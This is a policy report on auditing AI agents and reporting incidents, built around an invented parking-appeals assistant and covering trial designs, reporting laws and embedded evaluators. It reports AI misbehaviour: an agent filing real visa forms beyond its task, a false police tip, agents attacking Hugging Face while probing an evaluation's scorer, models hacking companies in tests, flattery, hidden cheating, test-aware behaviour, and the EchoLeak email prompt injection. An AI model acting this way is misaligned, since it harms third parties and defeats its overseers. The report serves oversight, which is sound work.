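| Randomised trial | Groups chosen by lot | The effect, within a margin for chance |
| Test accounts | The assistant's responses to made-up drivers | How the assistant behaves, but not what happens at the tribunal |

### Difference-in-differences on the appeals assistant

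Suppose a similar invented city does not have the assistant. Appeals there also started at 8,000 a month.

| Monthly appeals | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal with the assistant | 8,000 | 12,000 | +4,000 |
| Tribunal without it | 8,000 | 9,000 | +1,000 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 3,000 |

If appeals in the two cities would have changed in the same way without the assistant, the first city would also have reached 9,000. About 3,000 of its appeals are therefore attributable to the assistant. But the assistant filed 5,000, so about 2,000 of its filings replaced appeals that would have been filed anyway. The before-and-after comparison gave only 1,000 replacements because it attributed all 4,000 additional appeals to the assistant.

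These are net figures. If 500 drivers in the first city gave up on appealing because of the queue, the assistant must have generated 3,500 new appeals to produce a net rise of 3,000, and only 1,500 of its filings would be replacements. Those 500 drivers would be among the people the tool harmed, but a count of appeals would not show them.

The assistant's share of the delay can also differ greatly from its share of the appeals. It generated a quarter of the 12,000 appeals, but without it the tribunal would have received 9,000, fewer than the 10,000 it can decide. On these figures, the assistant accounts for all of the growth in the queue. If the tribunal would have received 11,000 appeals without it, the assistant would account for half. The auditor should therefore apply the same method to waiting times as well as to the number of appeals.

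The estimate depends on the assumption that appeals would have changed by similar amounts in the cities without the assistant. She can't observe this directly, but she can check whether their appeals rose and fell together in the years before the assistant arrived. She can also repeat the calculation for a date before the launch, when the estimated effect should be close to zero. Neither check would catch a local event that coincided with the launch, such as a batch of badly placed signs.

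She also has to decide whether moving alike means adding the same number or growing by the same percentage. Both assumptions give 3,000 here because the cities started with the same number. If the second tribunal had gone from 4,000 to 4,500, subtracting its increase would give 3,500, while applying its 12.5% growth to the first city would still give 3,000.

A single comparison city doesn't show how much appeals vary by chance. With 20 similar cities, the auditor could see how often appeals rise by 4,000 where nobody has the assistant. If the assistant had no effect and the city with it was otherwise no different from the rest, that city's rise would be the largest of the 21 only about 5% of the time.

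When chatbots are available everywhere, drivers in the second city can also ask one to draft an appeal, so part of the increase of 1,000 there may come from AI. The estimate of 3,000 then measures what the assistant adds to the effect of ordinary chatbots rather than the total effect of AI. To get closer to the total, an auditor could compare services that require a long written argument with services that use a short form, where AI saves people less work.

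### Staggered roll-outs

If the operator introduces the assistant in one city after another, each launch provides another test. A nationwide change in parking law would affect every city at once, whereas the assistant's effect should appear in each city after its own launch date. This evidence is more convincing than a single before-and-after comparison, as long as the operator did not choose the order based on where appeals were already rising.

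The auditor should compare each city only with cities that have not yet received the tool. Suppose the tool adds 1,000 appeals in a city's first month and 2,000 in its second, and one city receives it in January and another in February. Between January and February, the tool raises appeals by 1,000 in both cities, so an auditor who uses the first city as the comparison for the second would find no effect.

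An operator can make such an audit possible with little effort by deciding the rollout order in advance and recording the launch dates. Reconstructing a comparison is much harder once the whole country has the tool.

### Randomised trials

Assigning the tool at random removes the suspicion that the cities or drivers who received it were different to begin with. But the auditor has to randomise at the right level. If she offers the assistant to half the drivers in one city, she can learn whether it helps them win, but not how it affects the queue, because both groups wait in the same one. If the wait grows by two months for everybody, comparing the groups will show no difference.

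She could instead assign whole cities at random. This captures the effect of the queue, but it needs many cities because appeals also vary for other reasons. Suppose the change in monthly appeals has a standard deviation of 1,500 between cities. With ten cities in each group, the standard error of the difference is 1,500 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 670 appeals. An effect of 3,000 would be clear, but she could easily miss one of 1,000.

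A two-stage trial can isolate the effect on people who don't use the tool. The auditor first randomly assigns cities to different levels of access, so that none, a quarter or half of the drivers in each city are offered the assistant. She then randomly selects which drivers get the offer. Drivers without an offer are comparable across all the cities and differ systematically only in how many of their neighbours have the assistant. If they wait longer where more neighbours have it, the tool is the likely cause.

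Such a trial requires the operator to hold back a product it could sell and the tribunals to share their records. It also delays help for some drivers, and other people who never agreed to take part may wait longer. Introducing the tool in stages, in random order, avoids withholding it permanently and gives much of the same evidence.

### Test accounts that imitate users

An auditor can answer a narrower question with test accounts, without waiting for a launch or a tribunal's statistics. She poses as a driver and watches what the assistant does. In the invented example, she could make up 100 fines as test cases, half with a good ground of appeal and half with none. If the assistant recommends appealing in 45 of the 50 hopeless cases, its advice probably adds to the queue. She could also submit the same facts in English and Portuguese and compare the advice.

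Because she wrote the cases, she knows the right answer to each and can change one detail at a time. But she can't learn from them how many real drivers have hopeless cases or follow the advice. She should also stop the assistant before it submits anything, preferably working on a test version of the tribunal's website, so that her audit doesn't send the tribunal false appeals and make other people wait.

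### Counting access gained

Many extra requests come from people with every right to make them, although the calculations so far have treated an additional appeal as a burden. mySociety, a charity that builds online tools for contacting public bodies, holds that digital processes should make it easier to deal with government, and that this is good for individuals even though it burdens authorities. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* points out that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, which also helps agencies understand it. Rosenbaum adds that American experience suggests AI may be particularly useful to people less proficient in English.

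Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate or deliberately maintain paperwork that discourages claims, and that Britain's benefits department bases its budgets on past take-up. In the invented example, the baseline of 8,000 appeals a month before the assistant may therefore have been too low. If drivers with good cases used to pay because the form was daunting, a return to 8,000 would shorten the queue but bring back that injustice.

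The British benefits tribunal decided 20,000 cases at a hearing in April to June 2026 and changed the decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of them, so about 12,000 people gained from appealing. The share was also 60% a year earlier, but it is too early to tell whether the additional appeals are as sound as the old ones. Cases were 37 weeks old on average when the tribunal closed them, and new appeals had been fairly stable until the autumn of 2025, so most of the surge was probably still in the queue.

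Success rates also depend on which cases are counted. England's local government ombudsman upheld 3,665 complaints in 2024–25, which was 83% of those it investigated in detail but only 17% of the 22,010 complaints and enquiries it handled. The 83% leaves out everything the office turned away early, and the 17% includes people who only had a question. In Wales, the ombudsman intervened in 18% of the complaints it closed, down from 20% the year before. If it also closed 10% more complaints, the number of interventions barely changed. The additional complaints could have had little merit, but an overloaded office might also have missed some good ones.

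An overseer needs to know the success rate of the appeals that would not have been made without the tool. Offering the tool to a small, randomly chosen group can help estimate it. Suppose that out of 10,000 drivers without an offer, 900 appeal and 360 win, while out of 10,000 with an offer, 1,200 appeal and 450 win. The offer led to 300 more appeals and 90 more wins, so the additional appeals appear to succeed about 30% of the time. The overall success rate shows a smaller decline, from 40% to 37.5%, because it also includes the appeals that drivers would have made anyway.

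At that rate, the assistant's 3,000 additional appeals a month would overturn about 900 fines that drivers would otherwise have paid. This estimate assumes the assistant does not improve the chances of people who would have appealed anyway. The auditor should check a sample of successful appeals against the evidence, since a false statement about a missing sign can win an appeal that should have failed.

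An audit should report both those 900 drivers whose fines were cancelled and everybody who waited in the queue. It can't simply subtract the delay from the savings, because one is time and the other is money, and they may fall to different people. The auditor should report who gains and who waits, by income, language and use of the tool. If the winners are mostly confident drivers who could have written their own appeals, while people without internet access bear most of the delay, the case for the assistant is much weaker than it appears from the total. Delay also reduces the value of access, because a benefit claimant who wins after a year has spent that year without the money.

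## Reporting and investigating incidents

An outcome audit can take a year or more, but some harms need a response within days. If a bad update to the hypothetical appeals assistant spoiled a day's filings, someone would have to warn the tribunal, save the evidence and find the cause before it happened again.

Medicine and aviation have long relied on adverse-event reporting, in which an agency collects reports of harm from companies, professionals and sometimes the public. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such a system would need for AI. The system's designers must decide which events count, what a report contains, who files it and by when, who can read it, and how to penalise those who fail to report or protect those who report candidly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called adverse-event reporting a "critical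 first step" towards weighing the benefits and costs of regulation, and California passed a reporting law a few months later.

### What counts as an incident

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use a broad definition of an AI incident from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to people's health, property, communities, the environment, critical infrastructure or legally protected rights.

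In October 2026, three US agencies published a narrower definition in voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the guidance's central term, "super intelligence control incident". In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks through the limits its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directs, for instance through hidden instructions.

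The two definitions cover different failures of the invented assistant. If it files an appeal without the approval its operator requires, it has broken a limit, which resembles a control incident even if the driver wins. If it tells the tribunal that "there was no sign" because it truthfully describes an old photograph, it has broken no limit, but it may have harmed the warden whose honesty the appeal puts in doubt. The growing queue doesn't involve a broken limit either, but it could fall under the OECD definition, which allows for a series of events and several systems. Anyone monitoring harm to third parties therefore needs a definition based on harm.

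The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Near misses are useful because there are more of them, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. Suppose the invented operator's software blocks 400 false statements a month and misses ten. If an update doubled both numbers, the operator might need weeks to notice the increase in missed statements, but the blocked statements would rise from about 13 a day to 27, which would stand out within a day or two.

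But a broad definition can produce more reports than anyone can read. Suppose a regulator wanted a separate report of every false statement an agent makes to a public body. The invented assistant would generate ten a month. A thousand similar tools would generate 10,000, and about 30 full-time staff would be needed to read them at half an hour each. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a short list of severe events that companies must report, and accepting voluntary reports of the rest. For minor faults, a monthly count from each operator would take even less work to review, as long as operators reported sudden clusters separately.

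### What companies must report by law

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
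- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

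A loss of control that injures one person is reportable, so the threshold is not always catastrophic harm. But most harm that an ordinary agent does to a third party, such as a false accusation, a lost record or a longer wait, is well below that threshold. The operator of the hypothetical assistant would have a duty to report only if it also trained frontier models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. The two share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened a portal on 10 November 2026 where large developers must register, and that penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum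 is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closer to covering ordinary harm. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the developers, to report serious incidents, including a death or serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. But the Act defines "high-risk" by a list of uses. A system that helped the invented tribunal decide appeals might be on the list, but a tool that helps drivers write appeals probably isn't.

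The start date of Article 73 has also become less clear. Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the European Commission's guidelines on it to bind companies from August 2026. In July, however, an amending law, the Omnibus, moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay may not formally extend to Article 73, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the main requirements for those systems. But a duty that applies only to high-risk systems can have little effect before the rules that identify them apply, so an overseer should not count on these reports before December 2027. A separate rule already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

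The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour, as CNA explained in September 2026. Existing laws apply in particular circumstances. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed. Neither rule would help a driver whose hearing is delayed.

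| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does it cover an ordinary agent's harm to a third party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Only in extreme cases, such as an injury after loss of control |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Much as in California |
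| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Generally 15 days, with less time for a death or for disrupted infrastructure | Yes, if the system is high-risk and the harm is serious |
| US federal law | No general duty | Particular cases, such as cyber incidents that matter to investors | Depends on the rule | Rarely |

Congress may change this. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced in June, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. That draft would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and would override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). One national rule would spare companies duplicate reports but stop states from covering harms that Congress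 left out. No such proposal had become law as of November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*.

### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives them 72 hours, starting when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second condition, a company could postpone the deadline by delaying its own conclusion.

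A short deadline lets others protect themselves sooner, but the developer will know less when it reports. Both states therefore allow developers to amend a report when they learn more. Neither requires it, so an early misunderstanding could go uncorrected. A better rule would require a brief warning within days and a full explanation some weeks later.

Neither deadline covers the time before the company notices an incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, most of which had passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Even if New York's deadline had applied, it could have shortened the delay by only a few days.

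Detection was also slow in another of Anthropic's tests. According to Hoefer, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and Anthropic disclosed them in October. The department processed none of them.

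To find incidents sooner, a developer has to look for them instead of waiting for complaints. It could compare the websites an agent contacted with the ones the task required, and review any mismatch the same day. The recipient of an agent's message can also help if it knows whom to contact. An agent identifier on the tip might have led the Philadelphia police to Anthropic in July.

Both state laws require developers to report incidents to a state office and, if someone is in imminent danger, to an appropriate authority such as the police. Unlike data breach laws, their reporting rules do not require developers to tell the people harmed.

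### Who sends reports and who reads them

Developers know the most about their models but may not see the consequences, so a reporting system also needs other sources. California and New York both accept reports from the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* provides a confidential portal for these reports. But each state's office must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public, so a tribunal that reported a strange batch of appeals would have no guarantee that anyone read its report.

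A person can also struggle to find the right office to report to. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists many separate reporting channels, several of them mainly for security flaws. Gailmard and colleagues suggest extending systems that people already use. Under their proposal, a hospital would report a faulty AI device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, and agencies would forward reports to other agencies they concern.

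Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that all the companies that supply and run a tool should report incidents, partly because developers often cannot see how downloaded models are used. They also object to using the computing power spent on training to decide who must report, because it does not reflect how much an agent does unsupervised, where it works or which tools it has. For example, a less capable model that can file legal documents may do more harm to strangers than a more capable one that only chats.

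Companies have a reason to stay silent about incidents, since a frank report shows what failed and who knew about it. Hoefer points out that this information can be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. American aviation addresses this through a voluntary reporting system run by NASA. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the system gives people who report incidents a shield from civil liability and immunity from certain penalties, such as suspension of a pilot's certificate, and publishes only anonymised reports. Of the 11 systems they compared, only the AI Incident Database was run outside government, and it gives reporters no formal protection.

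Protecting incident reports can make it harder for the people harmed to obtain compensation, because they may need the same facts. A law could protect the report but leave the underlying logs available to a court. Even with protection, voluntary systems miss many events, which is why Gailmard and colleagues want reporting of severe events to be mandatory.

### Preserving evidence and reconstructing events

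A report to California or New York must include little more than a date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. That may be enough to alert officials to a problem, but it isn't enough to find the cause. Ezell and colleagues describe what investigators need, separating what every report should include from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it.

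| Kind of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts that do not identify the user | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it |
| System documentation | The exact model and system version, and settings that are not sensitive | Training information, a log of changes, and secure access to the system |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version and abilities | What the agent attempted, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

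The person who receives the first report should stop any automatic deletion at once. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation. If a customer's agent had sent the Philadelphia tip under such a policy, the agent's logs could have disappeared before anyone discovered the tip. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping logs for longer where an agent can spend money or do serious harm. Some customers arrange for the developer to keep nothing, which protects their privacy but may make a full investigation impossible.

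Investigators can then look for three types of cause. System factors come from how companies built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the term does not imply that it thinks as people do. In the invented false filing, the operator's template is a system factor because it turned "no sign in the photograph" into "there was no sign". The old photograph is a contextual factor. The assistant's failure to notice that the date mattered is an error of understanding. Each suggests a different correction, and fixing the template would protect later drivers even if the map service kept supplying old photographs.

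Sometimes even the developer can't easily identify the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. The company concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem in combination. An investigator who tested the changes one at a time could have missed the cause, so the log of changes should let investigators restore any earlier combination.

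Reproducing a mistake can also take many runs because a model can respond differently to the same inputs. If the invented assistant repeats its mistake in one run out of 20, an investigator needs about 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, according to the formula for sampling filings.

Many agents also produce a reasoning trace, text in which the model works through the task before acting. The trace can point to a misunderstanding or a plan to cheat, but it does not always accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the cheating. Investigators should therefore check a trace against what the agent did, as they would the agent's own report.

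### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a security evaluation that, in Matias and Zhang's words, had "insufficient safeguards". No customer had asked for it. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and coverage by Fortune, the events unfolded as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
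| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, publish reports |

The victim disclosed the attack four days before the developer identified its own agents as the likely source. Under a system that relied only on developers' reports, any investigation would have started later.

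It is debatable whether SB 53 required a report. The attack caused no known death or injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the category for deceiving the developer seems relevant. The developer could argue that the agents did not deceive it, or that the event did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion for tests probably would not apply, because it covers only tests designed to provoke such deception. If the event did qualify, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July if the state's law had been in force.

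METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* went much further than either state's form. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Examining one agent's log could not have shown that the failure involved a large group.

METR was more cautious about the motive. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Investigators can check a count of messages against other logs, but they can't check a motive inferred from generated text as reliably. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. The investigation also concentrated on the agents, whereas an overseer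 would want to know who judged the safeguards sufficient and why. An event in a developer's own test also cannot show how often customers' agents harm outsiders.

Disclosure had one clear benefit in prompting other developers to look for similar events. Matias and Zhang report that they quickly found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during security tests.

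### Publishing lessons

Other companies can learn from an incident only if they hear enough about it. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Both will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The exemptions protect trade secrets and make it harder for attackers to copy a method, but a summary published a year later comes too late to help an operator whose tool has the same fault now.

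Advisories that leave out too much have a similar drawback. In 2025, researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, but Ezell and colleagues found that the public advisories omitted details needed to determine why the assistant had obeyed the email, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the fix was adequate.

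An agency can also warn the organisations at risk directly. In a pilot that began in 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency notified more than 7,600 organisations of weaknesses in their systems. Gailmard and colleagues report that the warnings led to over 3 million vulnerabilities being mitigated. An AI regulator could do the same, without publishing anything that would help an attacker, if it knew which products used a faulty model or photograph service.

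Voluntary databases are the main public source of lessons so far. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two of them. In May 2024, the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and AIAAIC, which also collects controversies, held 905. Anyone can submit a case to either, and editors review it before publication, but nobody has an incentive to submit. The databases also organise their data differently, which makes them hard to combine.

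The AI Incident Database draws its cases from news articles, so, like the rest of the public record, it over-represents harm to users. Suppose that agents cause 100 incidents that harm their users and 100 that harm third parties, and that journalists report 20 of the first group and two of the second. Harm to users would then make up 91% of the incidents in the database but only half of those that occurred. If journalists began to report twice as many incidents from each group, the number of entries would double with no change in the amount of harm.

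News reports also rarely contain the logs needed to explain an incident. Ezell and colleagues describe two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. A database could list both as collisions with similar injuries and omit their different causes, which an engineer needs to know. Such databases are good for finding examples of what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it happens.

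### Harm without a single event

An incident report that lists one date, one system and one cause cannot describe the growing queue at the invented tribunal. Suppose four companies offer assistants, and each company's product generates 1,000 additional appeals a month. The tribunal can absorb 2,000 without delay, so each company could truthfully say that its product alone would cause no delay. Together the four products add 4,000, so the queue grows by 2,000 a month. No company can see the others' filings, and none has had a failure to report.

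SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires deaths or damage to arise from "a single incident". If agents cost ten million people $200 each through unrelated errors, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the law's damage threshold.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues found the same assumption in the draft guidelines for Article 73. They cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers divided their work into tasks that looked innocent and had Claude carry them out. Because the harm built up across many tasks, they argue, the draft would not clearly have made it reportable. They proposed three changes:

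- The guidelines should recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between AI systems as well as from one system acting alone.
- Reportable harm should explicitly include cumulative, systemic and non-physical harm from multiple occurrences.
- Users, researchers, civil society groups and whistleblowers should have a structured and confidential way to report.

The third change would do the most for the invented tribunal, which is the only party that can see the whole queue. The second change is harder to turn into a duty. A company can tell when its agent has deleted a database, but it may not know that its customers are slowing down a public service. If the duty were vague, companies would either report nothing or file a large number of reports as a precaution.

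One way around this is to let the affected service report first. The reporting form would need a start and end date instead of a single date, room for several products, and figures for demand and capacity. In the example, the tribunal could report a growing queue without claiming to know the cause, since finding the cause requires one of the slower comparisons used in an outcome audit. The regulator could then ask all four companies for their filing counts for the same months. Those counts would show how quickly filings had grown across the four products, although no company had anything unusual in its own logs.

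## Choosing auditors and giving them access

A regulator that asked those four companies for their filing counts would have to trust the numbers or send an auditor to check them. How useful the check is depends on who selects and pays the auditor, what she may see, who sets her questions, whether she may publish the answers, and what the company has to do after a bad finding.

### Four kinds of auditor

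Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes between developers, third-party evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers, who disclose different things because their interests differ. Audits can be grouped in much the same way, by who conducts them.

| Auditor | Who chooses and usually pays | What the auditor can see | Main weakness |
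|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: the company's own staff | The company | Potentially everything | The staff depend on the company for their jobs |
| Contracted: an outside firm or nonprofit that the company invites | The company chooses, and it or a donor pays | Whatever the agreement allows | The company can narrow the scope or choose a gentler auditor next time |
| Regulator-appointed | A public body chooses and pays, or charges the industry | Whatever the law allows | The regulator needs legal powers and people with the right skills |
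| Uninvited: researchers, journalists or campaigners | They choose themselves and find their own funding | Public information, and whatever a customer could see | The company can ignore them |

An audit by a company's own staff is usually called an internal audit, although the staff are not independent of the company. They can still report unwelcome results, as Anthropic's researchers did when they found signs in user feedback that the potential for harm was rising.

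Contracted auditors can publicly criticise the companies that invite them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report at the company's invitation and published its view that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR considered a survey about model use weak evidence of overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing. This case doesn't show how many critical findings remain private under other agreements.

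Uninvited auditors can ask and publish what they like, but they see much less than invited ones. The AI Agent Index, for example, needed no permission but had to rely on public information, and most of the companies didn't respond to it.

Regulator-appointed audits of advanced AI have almost no track record. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the bank. But a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they report to an authority with legal power over it. No study seems to have had all four kinds of auditor examine the same system, so the case for one over another rests on reasoning about incentives and on single examples.

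### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for safety risks, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. The risk also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone won't reveal these. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

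Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, and they treat these as separate aspects of access. The distinction is useful because more of one doesn't make up for too little of another. An auditor who could use the invented appeals assistant freely for a month, but never saw its change log, couldn't tell which update had introduced a fault. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

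An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. In a trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but under escort and on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

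OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

METR got better terms from Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without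 revealing the redacted text.

Those terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrowly defined work and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Readers of a report by one of Anthropic's evaluators therefore need to know which tier the evaluator was in.

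On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A second assessment will cover monitoring.
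- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's task looks more like consulting than auditing. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He also relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

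### What independent evaluators ask for

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. Its five conditions concern independence, variety, openness, protection from retaliation and access. The table compares three of the arrangements against four of these conditions.

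| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence: no ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no pay that depends on the findings | METR takes no money from AI companies | Apollo excludes staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation | Both evaluators are nonprofits |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Yes, but only METR has employee-like access | Yes, with a separate subject for each of the four | Two, with one researcher each |
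| Publication of findings and evidence, with redactions only for reasons such as privacy, security and trade secrets | No approval needed, and METR can publicly question redactions | Two reports, which can explain how redactions affect the conclusions | A broad summary, with no independent disclosure of redactions |
| Access like that of senior staff who do similar work, including private conversations with employees | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, with three exclusions | Agreed claims, models and periods, and employees whom OpenAI has authorised | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort |

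The letter lets companies protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, but makes no such exception for a model's architecture. Whether Anthropic meets the access condition may therefore depend on whether its own risk assessors can see the architecture.

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows Apollo to publish what employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz. Readers would then at least know that something is missing. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely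 because the information is unfavourable.

The remaining condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Suppose an auditor charges the operator of the invented assistant $100,000 a year and hopes to keep the work for five years. If the operator drops her after a harsh first report, she loses $400,000 in expected fees. Her reputation makes up for this only if future clients want a strict auditor. If ten operators instead paid into a common fund, and a public body assigned auditors by lot for a fixed fee, the same report would not reduce her income.

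Tom's Hardware reports that METR is funded by donations from individuals and philanthropic organisations and by public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic doesn't pay METR a fee that it could cut, but any company can decline to invite an evaluator back.

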